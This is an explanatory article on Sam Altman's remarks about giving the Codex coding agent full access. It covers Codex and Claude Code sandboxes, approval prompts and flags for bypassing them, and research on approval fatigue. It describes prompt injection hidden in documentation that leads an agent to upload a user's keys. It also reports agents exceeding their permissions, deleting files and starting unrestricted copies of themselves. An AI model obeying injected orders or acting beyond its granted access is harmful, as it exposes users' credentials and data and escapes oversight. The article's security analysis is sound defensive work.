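# Sam Altman's warning that people will give AI agents too much access

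## Coding agents, approval prompts and what full access means

In January 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told developers that he had resolved never to let Codex, the company's coding agent, run unsupervised on his computer, but he abandoned the resolution after about two hours.

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or using websites. A coding agent does this to write and repair software. Codex and Claude Code, a competing product from the AI company Anthropic, can both run on a user's own computer, alongside the user's files. This accounts for much of their usefulness and most of their danger. An agent can act on its own mistakes, while a chatbot's bad suggestion has no effect until a person acts on it. Codex has two settings that restrict the agent, and a user needs no skill to turn off both by choosing "full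 access".

### The agent loop

The model behind a coding agent runs on the company's servers and only takes in text and produces more text. An ordinary program on the user's computer does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together. The program sends the model the user's request, standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a note of the current folder. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds its output to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model, which can then request another command. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further request. A single instruction can set off hundreds of these steps.

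A command has no effect on the computer until the program runs it, so the program is the natural place for a check. It can refuse the command, or pause and prompt the user for approval.

The loop also exposes agents to prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page, file or message and an agent reads and obeys them. The model receives the user's request and the contents of every file and web page the agent has opened as one long text. Labels mark the source of each part and how much weight it should carry, but nothing in the loop itself stops a model from treating a sentence in a file as an order. For example, a page of documentation might include a line telling any AI agent to copy the user's passwords to a certain web address. A human reader would find that line absurd, but a model may treat it as part of its task. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the main reference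 page for Codex's safety settings, warns users of this risk at the point where they can turn on network access or web search.

### The sandbox and the approval policy

Codex has two separate controls on what the agent can do. The sandbox, enforced by the operating system, limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must show the user an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the agent works without stopping inside the sandbox's limits, and the approval policy applies when a task needs something beyond them.

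An approval prompt protects the user only if the user reads it and judges it correctly. The sandbox works even if nobody is paying attention or the model behaves badly. It also covers any program that the agent's commands start, so a package installer or a test runner has the same limits as the command that launched it. Simon Willison, a developer outside the company, examined the design in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) and reported strong isolation on both macOS and Linux. Commands could write only to folders the user had approved and had no outgoing network access by default.

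Codex offers three sandbox modes. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, a guide to OpenAI's summer 2026 changes, gives their limits as follows.

| Sandbox mode | Reading files | Changing files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Anywhere | Nowhere | Blocked |
| `workspace-write` | Anywhere | Project folder and temporary folders | Blocked |
| `danger-full-access` | Anywhere | Anywhere | Open |

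"Anywhere" here means anywhere the user's own account can access. The middle mode, `workspace-write`, is the usual default. OpenAI recommends it, with prompts for anything beyond it, when a user starts Codex in a folder under version control (a system that records every change to a project so that people can undo it). In other folders, where a bad edit is harder to reverse, OpenAI recommends `read-only`. Even inside a writable project, the version history and Codex's own configuration folder stay read-only, so an agent can't damage the record that would undo its work or loosen its own limits.

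Codex now has two main approval policies. Under `on-request`, the default, it asks when the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox. Under `never`, it does not ask at all. On its own, `never` does not give the agent full access and is fairly safe, because the sandbox still applies. Forbidden commands fail, and the agent does what it can without them.

Until August 2026, Codex also had a stricter policy, `untrusted`, which made it ask before running commands that could change anything, even where the sandbox already allowed the change. OpenAI retired the policy in version 0.149.0 on 20 August, according to Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, and a configuration that still names it now produces an error. A user who wants to see each edit before it happens can run Codex in `read-only` mode, where every edit counts as leaving the sandbox. Users can also write rules for particular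 commands, such as requiring a prompt before anything that publishes code.

Before version 0.150.0, according to Vaughan, the Linux and Windows versions of the sandbox allowed a command when they could not determine whether the rules permitted access to a file; they now block it. The sandbox covers only the commands that Codex itself runs. Users can also add outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting services to AI models, but Bolin notes that these tools have to provide their own safeguards. The basic arrangement has been stable, and Crosley's *Codex CLI Guide 2026* describes the same reliance on operating-system sandboxes in version 0.172.0, released on 24 November 2026.

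### Full access and "YOLO mode"

Full access combines `danger-full-access`, which removes the sandbox, with `never`, which turns off approval prompts. Users who start Codex from the command line can set both with the flag `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`. OpenAI evidently chose that name to make people hesitate, but the flag also has a short alias, `--yolo`. In *Command line options*, OpenAI tells people to use the flag only "inside an externally hardened environment", meaning a machine or container already sealed off from anything valuable. In the desktop app, users select "Full access" from a menu beneath the box where they write requests.

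YOLO stands for "you only live once", slang for taking a risk without worrying about it. *YOLO Mode*, an explainer from Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, describes the term as a community nickname for running any AI agent with every action approved in advance. It is unclear which tool's users coined the term. By 2026 it had gone from programmers' jokes to the official manual of at least one product.

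Docker's list of YOLO switches also includes `--full-auto`, an older Codex flag that, despite its name, kept the sandbox on and the network off. OpenAI deprecated the flag during 2026 and then removed it, so older tutorials that recommend it no longer work as written.

Claude Code's equivalent is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which starts the program in `bypassPermissions` mode. The first time a user chooses it, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without checks. Claude Code stores the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions. Anthropic says the mode offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions and should run only in isolated environments. The mode still has a few checks, including a prompt before a recognised command to delete the user's home folder or the whole disk. Since version 2.1.311, users have been able to turn off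 that prompt too by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

Default settings have also changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an option with fewer interruptions, in which a second AI model allows or blocks the riskier actions in the user's place. At the time, Claude Code asked by default before every file edit and every command. By November 2026, new terminal sessions started in auto mode. Codex offers a similar automatic review as an option. A Claude Code user who never changes the settings therefore sees far fewer prompts than a year earlier, without having switched to full access.

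### One task under three settings

Suppose a user keeps a small web application in a project folder and asks Codex to update the application's charting library to the newest version and run the tests. The library is a package, a bundle of code that other people maintain, and the new version is on a public server. Codex has to read the file that lists the project's packages, change the library's version number, run an installer that downloads the new code, and run the tests.

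In `read-only` mode with prompts on, the agent can read the list on its own but needs approval to go further. It prompts the user before changing the version number, again before running the installer, which needs to write files and reach the network, and a third time before running the tests. If a test fails, repairing a line of code requires a fourth prompt, and rerunning the tests requires a fifth. A user who refuses them all still gets a description of what needs to change. If the approval policy is `never`, the user gets only that description, because the edits and the download fail without a prompt.

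Under the default settings, the agent reads the list and changes the version number without a prompt, because the file is in the project folder. The installer needs the network, which the sandbox blocks, so Codex shows the user the command and waits for approval. If the user allows it, the download goes ahead. The agent can then run the tests, make repairs and rerun the tests without another prompt, provided that the tests do not need the network. If the user refuses, the project will list a version of the library that is not installed, and the agent will have to report the job as unfinished.

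When a coding agent asks to install a package, the user sees a short, familiar command. Package installers commonly let a package run its own setup script during installation, so a user who approves the command also allows a script written by a stranger, which hardly anyone will have read.

With full access, the agent runs the same commands in the same order, but Codex doesn't block any of them or ask for approval. The user doesn't need to be there while it works, and eventually gets a message that the tests have passed. If all goes well, the project ends up in the same state as under the default settings, and the user has saved one click. The lost protection makes no visible difference unless the agent makes a mistake, the setup script is malicious, or the agent comes across an injected instruction.

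### What an unrestricted agent can reach

Without a sandbox, an agent has the same powers over the computer as the person who started it, and on an ordinary computer those extend well beyond the project. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex running this way "can do everything the user can do".

Full access includes the user's documents, photographs and other projects, along with files on any connected external or shared drive. The agent can read, overwrite or delete these files, and a file deleted from the command line usually does not go to the recycle bin. If a folder syncs with an online storage service, the deletion may spread to the online copy.

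Programmers' computers also hold many saved passwords and keys in plain files. These include keys for logging in to remote servers, credentials for cloud-computing accounts, and database passwords, which projects store in small settings files usually named `.env`. An agent with a key to a company's servers can change or delete what is on them, so the damage can extend beyond the laptop.

Web browsers add a third kind of exposure. After someone logs in to a website, the browser keeps a cookie, a small piece of data that lets the site recognise that person on later visits. Anyone who copies a valid cookie may be able to enter the account without a password. Browsers encrypt this data to varying degrees, but a program running as the same user is well placed to read it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists searching for credentials, tokens, cookies and other session data among the things that Codex's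 automatic reviewer should block.

By default, Codex can already read files almost anywhere on the computer, and whatever it reads goes to the model on OpenAI's servers. The default settings do keep it from changing anything outside the project or sending data elsewhere. Full access removes those limits, which makes prompt injection a serious risk. For example, the instructions page for the new charting library might contain a hidden order to upload the user's server keys. Under the default settings, an agent that follows the order can open the key file, but the network block stops the upload, and the user sees a request to contact an unknown address. With full access, the upload goes through without such a request. Full access also makes the agent more likely to come across such an order, because Codex then searches the live web by default instead of a stored index of pages that OpenAI maintains.

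Security engineers have an old rule called least privilege, under which a person or program should get only the access that its task needs. Updating a charting library needs write access to one folder and a connection to one or two servers, and full access goes far beyond that. The default settings come much closer, though they still allow more reading than the task needs. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes how a user can narrow access further by writing a profile that makes the project folder writable, forbids the agent to open `.env` files or the folder of server keys, and allows connections only to named addresses. If those addresses include the package server, the whole update could run without prompts and without exposing the rest of the computer.

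Profiles therefore give users an option between constant interruptions and no limits. But users have to work out in advance which folders and addresses a task will need and write them into a configuration file, and OpenAI still labels the feature as beta. Turning on full access takes one short flag or one click in a menu.

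## What Altman said and the argument it contains

Altman told the story of his broken resolution at a town hall that OpenAI held for software developers on the afternoon of 26 January 2026. In an announcement reproduced by the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp (2026), he wrote on 25 January that the event would take place "tomorrow", with a YouTube livestream at 4 pm Pacific time. That was 9 am on 27 January in Tokyo, and some accounts give the later date.

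OpenAI wanted to hear what developers needed from its next tools, so Altman took questions for about an hour from the room and the social network X. The company described the guests as "builders from across the AI ecosystem" in its forum notice for the recording, *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*. The guests included founders of small AI companies, an independent developer working with Codex and several students.

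### The question and the answer

An audience member asked which failures people most underestimate as agents run more production systems, the live software that a business and its customers depend on. The questioner suggested security, cost and reliability, and also asked which difficult work was underfunded.

The financial news site Wallstreetcn published the whole answer in *"We really messed up"! Ultraman rarely live-streams "reflection"* (2026). The text was translated from English into Chinese and back, which turned "Altman" into "Ultraman", so it is a good guide to the content and order of his answer but not to his exact words. Two other accounts quote parts of the answer in the original English.

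Altman said that there were problems everywhere and picked out one that had surprised him. When he started using Codex, he did not know how things would develop, but he was "so confident" that he would never give it complete, unsupervised access to his computer, according to Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), a written summary of the session. The agent's actions looked reasonable and he hated approving every command, so after about two hours he decided to give it full access for a while and see what happened. He told the audience that he had never turned full access off again, and that he thought others had had similar experiences.

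He then described a more general worry. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* reports him saying that the failures are "maybe catastrophic" when they happen, "but the rates are so low" that people will slide into an attitude of "you know what, YOLO and hopefully it'll be okay".

As models become more capable, he went on, it gets harder to understand everything they do. A model might be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A complicated problem might come up over weeks or months of use, or people might introduce a security hole into whatever they were building. Whatever his listeners thought of science-fiction stories about AI out of control, he said, he expected something more ordinary to happen. The tools are so powerful and enjoyable, and the pressure to adopt them so great, that people get carried along without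 thinking enough about how complicated they are to run or whether the sandboxes around them are secure.

Altman ended with a prediction, which Stellar Moments quotes in English. He said that the models' capability will rise steeply, that people will get used to how they behave and "decide we trust them", and that without "very good big-picture security infrastructure" around the models, "we will sleepwalk into something". He added that building that infrastructure would be a good idea for a start-up.

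The published versions differ in two ways that affect the meaning. In The Decoder and Wallstreetcn, people sleepwalk into a "crisis", while in the English quotation they sleepwalk into "something", which could be much milder. The timing of the problems also differs. In The Decoder's summary, they could go unnoticed for weeks or months, which implies they were there all along. In Wallstreetcn's transcript, they arise after weeks or months of use, which could also describe an agent that works well at first and later goes wrong. The Decoder's version fits better with what Altman had just said about the models becoming harder to understand.

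### The argument in four premises

Altman was answering a question on the spot and did not set out a formal argument, but his remarks contain one:

1. Approving an agent's actions is tiresome and the agent seems to behave reasonably, so people give it full access.
2. Failures are rare but may be catastrophic, so people's experience keeps confirming that they were right to give it access.
3. As models become more capable and harder to follow, faults can go unseen for weeks or months.
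4. The "big picture security infrastructure" that would catch these failures and faults does not exist.

Conclusion: we will "sleepwalk into something".

The first premise includes two motives, annoyance and trust, which call for different remedies. If annoyance were the only motive, a product that asked fewer and better questions would solve much of the problem. Trust is harder to deal with because it grows as the agent improves, and users who see fewer mistakes have less and less reason to watch what it does.

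The second premise explains why people don't change their minds afterwards. Someone whose agent wrecked a project every week would soon turn the prompts back on. If the agent does serious damage only once in several years, its user first has a long run of uneventful sessions, and each one feels like evidence that the agent is safe. This is a natural reading of Altman's remark that people will get used to the models and decide to trust them, though he did not spell it out.

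The third premise adds a different kind of failure to the argument. Users usually find out quickly when an agent deletes a folder, but a security hole in new software may have no effect until an attacker finds it. Approval prompts offer little protection against such holes, because a user who approves a command to run the tests learns almost nothing about flaws in the code being tested. Hidden faults would therefore remain a concern even if everyone went back to approving commands one at a time. The problem would get worse if companies stopped reading their own code, as an OpenAI developer cited by The Decoder expects them to.

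The fourth premise determines how much the other three matter. If some other safeguard reliably prevented or undid the damage, giving an agent full access would be a sensible way to save time. Altman's warning was conditional: we will sleepwalk into trouble if we don't build the infrastructure. He evidently thought that somebody could build it.

The argument also has a gap, because its premises mostly concern individuals and their computers while its conclusion is about "we". If a million people each ran a small, separate risk, some would regularly have projects ruined or passwords leaked. That would be miserable for them, but societies live with many losses of this kind. A crisis requires failures that happen together or spread. Failures could happen together because very many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model would be present in all its copies. They could spread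 because an agent with access to a company's servers can harm customers who never chose to use an agent. Altman did not make either point, although a misaligned model would be a clear case of a shared fault.

### What he left vague

Altman called the failure rate low but gave no figure, and he did not say how likely the bad outcome is or when to expect it. "Catastrophic", which he qualified with "maybe", could mean that one person loses a year's work or that a hospital system goes down. This makes his warning hard to disprove. Even a year without a catastrophe would not count against it, because his argument implies that there will be long quiet periods.

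He did not define the security infrastructure either. He came closest to explaining it earlier in the session, when a Stanford student who runs a biosecurity start-up asked him where safety fitted into OpenAI's plans. Altman compared AI to fire, which cities first tried to restrict and later learned to live with through fire codes and flame-resistant materials. *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) reports that he wanted AI security to shift in a similar way from "blocking" to "resilience", and that he called for "a society-wide effort" instead of relying on AI companies to block every misuse.

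If he had the same thing in mind for agents, the missing infrastructure would be mostly common standards and defences that no single company controls. But he did not connect the two answers, and his suggestion that it would make a good start-up points towards something a company could sell. This makes the fourth premise hard to test, because nobody can establish that the infrastructure is missing without some idea of what it would look like.

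### The rest of the session

In the same hour, Altman described a similar change of mind about privacy. Asked how ChatGPT's memory of its users would develop, he said he was now ready to let it look at "my whole computer and my whole internet". The idea had once made him uncomfortable, but he now thought the value was too great. He called himself lazy, guessed that most users were too, and did not want to spend time sorting his memories into work and personal. He still objected to glasses that record everything.

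Letting a model read everything is less drastic than letting it act, and Altman was more careful about what a model might do with the information than about letting it read. When a developer asked for a way to sign in to other companies' apps with a ChatGPT account, Altman said that OpenAI would build one, but he was uneasy about letting ChatGPT decide what to tell those apps about its user. Stellar Moments quotes him as calling the idea "very scary". A close friend knows which secrets to share with whom, and he thought that models had not fully reached that level. He was still careful about some kinds of access, but he had stopped worrying about the kinds that he found useful every day.

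Altman told the Stanford student that if something went "visibly really wrong" with AI in 2026, biology "would be a reasonable bet". He thought the current approach of restricting access to models and filtering dangerous requests would not work for much longer. Naming biology is consistent with his warning about agents, because that warning answered a question about the most underestimated failure, which need not be the worst or the most likely. A gradual loss of caution is also unlikely to be visible within a year.

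### Two laptops

On 3 February, eight days after the town hall, Altman told the story again with a different ending, at the networking company Cisco's AI Summit in San Francisco. Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, asked him whether the excitement about personal agents was a passing fad. Altman said that OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a user's whole computer, was not. According to the transcript, Sozai's *Frontier Models & AI*, he again said that his resolution lasted about two hours, this time "because it was so useful". People had since persuaded him that he "really shouldn't have it running like that", and he now had two laptops until he could work out a better arrangement.

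This is hard to reconcile with his statement at the town hall that he had never turned full access off. People may have talked him out of full access during those eight days, possibly because they had heard him admit to it in public. Or he may have left the ending out the first time because the story was neater without it. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's Altman on fully AI companies, open source, infrastructure* (2026) reported the Cisco talk the same day and quoted his remark about the two hours, but did not mention the laptops.

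Altman did not explain how he divided his work between the two laptops. Presumably he gave the agent full access to one and kept whatever it must not touch on the other. That would be a crude sandbox, because the files on the second laptop would survive if the agent wiped the first one's disk. But the separation would not protect online accounts, since an agent logged in to someone's email can send or delete messages from any computer.

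Those accounts are also a large part of what makes an agent useful. In the same answer, Altman said that giving an agent full use of a computer and a web browser "with all your sessions", meaning the websites where the user is already logged in, "leads to incredible stuff". Running the agent on a second laptop with no accounts would be much safer, but it would lose most of that benefit.

Patel later asked which obstacles to AI were less obvious than energy and hardware. Altman first named the difficulty of balancing security and data access against usefulness. He did not think anyone had a great answer, and said that "a new kind of security or data access paradigm" had yet to be invented. That is bleaker than his view at the town hall, where he made the missing infrastructure sound like something a good start-up could build. An invention may take much longer than a known kind of product,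 which a company can build fairly quickly.

By the spring he sounded more relaxed about giving agents access to his personal life. In Sozai's *Sam Altman’s Vision For the Future!*, an interview from around the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, he said he had held out for "a few hours" before turning on what the company then called YOLO mode. The agent dealt with his messages and email, and he later asked it to look around his computer for ways to be useful. He had thought this "sort of irresponsible", but the change had been "so smooth, so uneventful". He said OpenAI had since found a more responsible way to do it but did not say what it was, and he did not mention the laptops. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), recorded at a conference held by the payments company Stripe in late April, he described using OpenClaw to control devices in his home and handle his messages.

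### His advice in July 2025

Six months before the town hall, Altman had publicly advised people to do the opposite of what he did with Codex. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could use websites and carry out multi-step tasks. In a post on X that day, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*, he recommended giving agents "the minimum access required to complete a task", which is the rule of least privilege. For example, he warned against telling an agent to go through one's email and do whatever was needed without asking, because a malicious message might trick it into revealing private information. He hoped people would adopt such tools "carefully and slowly".

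PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent* (2025) reported that Altman, in the same post, described the product as experimental and unsuitable for "high-stakes uses or with a lot of personal information". ChatGPT agent worked on its own separate computer, and OpenAI had trained it to ask permission before steps such as purchases. Codex with full access had neither safeguard, so by the standard of his own post, Altman took the greater risk with Codex.

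In his defence, models improved a good deal in those six months, and he told the Stripe audience that they seemed to have crossed a threshold around the end of 2025. But the danger he stressed in July was attackers who trick agents, and he did not mention it in his answer at the town hall. An agent's good behaviour on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that it will resist such attacks, because it can act sensibly for months and still follow instructions in the first well-made malicious email it reads.

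His post also said that, to handle the risk, OpenAI would "warn users heavily and give users freedom to take actions carefully". His experience with Codex is a small piece of evidence against that approach, because the warning did not stop him even though he had written it himself.

### How much one anecdote can show

Altman knew the risks at least as well as most users and could ask OpenAI's security engineers for advice. Yet he gave in on the first day, so it is hard to believe that people turn on full access only because they do not understand the risks.

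In other respects he is unlike the typical user. He runs the company that makes the product and has every reason to believe in it. His story is also good advertising, because it describes a tool so useful that even its maker could not resist it. This is one reason critics distrust warnings from people who sell what they warn about. If an agent ruined his laptop, he could replace it without noticing the cost. He also seems to have been using an early version. In the spring interview he dated the episode to when his team "first made the Codex app", and OpenAI released that app to the public on 2 February, a week after the town hall. The prompts that annoyed him may have been more frequent than those users see now.

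In each telling, Altman makes a firm resolution and quickly abandons it, but what happened afterwards varies. The Cisco version counts somewhat against his prediction, because if people could talk him out of full access, even for a while, the slide he described is not inevitable. But he had colleagues who knew how he was using the agent and felt able to object, and someone who works alone with a coding agent at home usually has nobody to do that. His belief that others had done the same was a guess, and he shared it with a room of people who build software with AI for a living.

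## Why people switch approval prompts off

Altman guessed that other users had given in as he had, and usage figures that Anthropic published later partly support this. Most Claude Code users have switched off at least some approval prompts, but only a minority of sessions run without any.

### From prompt to reflex to setting

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval prompts, nearly all of them for harmless actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without an approval prompt. The other 720 went beyond the sandbox's limits, and under manual approval each would have interrupted somebody. OpenAI's automatic reviewer refused seven. If the reviewer judged correctly, a person checking the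 same requests would have read about a hundred harmless ones for every one worth refusing.

Approval prompts interrupt the user, who has often turned to something else while the agent works and has to come back, read a command and work out what it is for. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who felt that prompts defeated the point of a fast tool: "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Careful reading almost never changes the answer, so the user starts to skim and then to click without reading. An unread approval rarely does any harm, because the command was almost certainly safe. By this stage the click protects nobody, and switching the prompts off seems harmless. Altman apparently went through all these stages in about two hours.

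Approval prompts give people little reason to read them. In most products a prompt shows only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs. Even an expert may learn little from such a line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which can run any code. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. Because the analysis covers only cases where damage occurred, these counts don't show how often uninformative prompts or unprompted actions lead to damage.

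Claude Code's approval prompts can also include the answer "Yes, don't ask again", which users see when they are most likely to be annoyed. According to Anthropic's documentation, that answer lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but permanently within the project for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system and can do far more damage. The resulting rule can be broader than the user intended. The security company UpGuard (2026) points out that Claude Code may propose a rule covering every form of a command, so that someone who has approved a few downloads from one site ends up allowing downloads from anywhere.

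### Warnings and permission screens before AI agents

Habituation is the weakening of a response as a stimulus repeats, and researchers had found it in people's responses to computer warnings long before coding agents existed. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* summarises an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) used brain imaging in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* and found that neural responses to security warnings also weaken with repetition.

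According to *When information security depends on font size*, people can become habituated even to a warning they have never seen, if it resembles familiar ones. Approval prompts are vulnerable to this because a request to delete a folder of photographs appears in the same box, with the same buttons, as a request to list its contents.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the screen that Android then showed users before they installed an app, listing what the app would be able to do. They surveyed 308 users and watched 25 others in a laboratory. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported in a talk that 17.5% of the survey respondents claimed to look at permissions, 17% of the laboratory participants did look during installation, and 42% had no idea that the permissions existed. Users saw this screen once per app, so a long run of prompts in a single sitting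 cannot explain the result. More likely, people had already decided that they wanted the app, and the screen was in the way. An approval prompt gets in the way in much the same manner when someone has just asked an agent to finish a job.

### How far users have loosened the controls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users let the agent run with every action approved automatically more often as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Anthropic took the gradual rise as a sign of steadily growing trust.

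Part of the rise may also be because the heaviest users liked automation more than other people from the start. The analysis covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it was published was averaging about five a day. Even among these users, more than half of sessions still had some manual approval, so Altman was unusually quick to switch approval prompts off.

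In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave further figures:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Approval prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permissions bypassed | 25% |
| Users who have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users who have written their own rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |

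The second row is closest to what Altman did, because bypassing permissions is Claude Code's counterpart to full access. The third row includes much milder steps, such as telling the agent once that it can run the tests without asking.

Many of the users' own rules are broader. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow every command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so an agent with such a rule can do almost anything by first writing it as a short script. It is unclear whether these percentages refer to all users or only to those with rules of their own. If they refer to all users, nearly everybody who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

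People who build these products also switch off approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python". They also found a settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which lets the agent start a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

An outside count by UpGuard found a similar pattern in 18,470 files that store Claude Code's rules for a project. Developers normally keep these files private, but these were public on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Without a prompt, about 22% let the agent delete files, 21% let it exchange data with any web address through the program `curl`, and 20% let it send code changes to a shared repository. About 14.5% allowed any Python command, and 2.6% allowed any shell command. Only 1.1% forbade anything.

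UpGuard, which sells risk-management products, overstated these results in its press release *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026). Permission to delete files is dangerous, but it is much less than unrestricted access to a computer. People who publish their settings files may also be less careful than average.

All these figures date from before 14 August 2026, when Anthropic began making automatic review the default on most plans, so they describe users who had to switch the prompts off themselves.

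### What developers report about their own habits

Two independent surveys from autumn 2026 help explain these choices. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the proportion ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

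Developers who reviewed code carefully or knew of the risks still often approved agents' actions without close review. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of those who did not. Heavy users probably hear of more problems and see more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Altman, who had publicly warned others against broad access, fits this pattern.

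Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it with other safeguards. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the prompts that remained. But those who inspected the line-by-line record of an agent's changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

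Altman's remarks combined annoyance and trust, and both motives appear in these interviews. Some people approved requests unread because they had a deadline or were tired of clicking. Others had watched the agent do well several times, and 31.8% of survey respondents said they paid less attention after such a run. The difference matters for products that learn from past approvals because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, a user who clicked "allow" a hundred times may only have been in a hurry.

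Neither survey used a representative sample, and Wu and colleagues discarded almost two-thirds of their submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. Both surveys also rely on self-reporting, and few people will admit to a researcher that they don't read security prompts.

### The study with 1,053 paid testers

If nearly every request is harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve nearly every request, so Anthropic's 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which does not get tired, approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Measuring attention requires showing people a dangerous request and seeing whether they refuse it.

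Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid testers responded to dangerous commands in approval prompts. It hired them through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic also checked the same commands with its own automatic review.

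The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Automatic review blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two had stopped, and the rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Automatic review blocked it | Automatic review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

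The testers let through about 86% of dangerous actions, compared with 11% for automatic review. Adding a human check after the automatic one would have stopped only six more commands.

The testers also got worse as a session went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Automatic review did equally well throughout. This is the most direct evidence that approval fatigue affects users of coding agents.

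The test results suggest that fatigue within a session is the smaller part of the problem. The testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start, when they had answered few prompts. They may have brought the habit of clicking from their everyday work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a computer that was not theirs. Asking less often would help people who are tired of prompts, but not people who cannot tell what a command does.

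The third possibility is the study's main weakness. The testers had no projects, photographs or passwords of their own at stake, and they presumably wanted to finish the job they were being paid for. A developer who sees a command that would erase two years of work has a much better reason to stop. The result also comes from Anthropic, which explained in the same article why it was about to replace manual approval with its own automatic review. Anthropic did not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were.

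In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for approval do not make people behave safely. He also noted that automatic review had let through 11% of dangerous commands. He most doubted Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection and wanted more independent confirmation of them.

People do much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 approved or refused each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The group refused those seven 59.6% of the time. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session took minutes, and more than a third of the actions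 deserved a refusal. By contrast, a coding agent's user sees a line of code in each prompt, answers prompts for hours, and gets perhaps one bad request in a hundred.

Even so, about a third of that group let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that the task had not mentioned. Participants in another group could set rules in advance, and 81% of the rules they set required the agent to ask them each time. Yet when the agent asked about actions beyond the task, they approved two-thirds of them.

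Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded each one for harm. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. These sessions were less artificial than the experiment, but users chose the type of approval themselves and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

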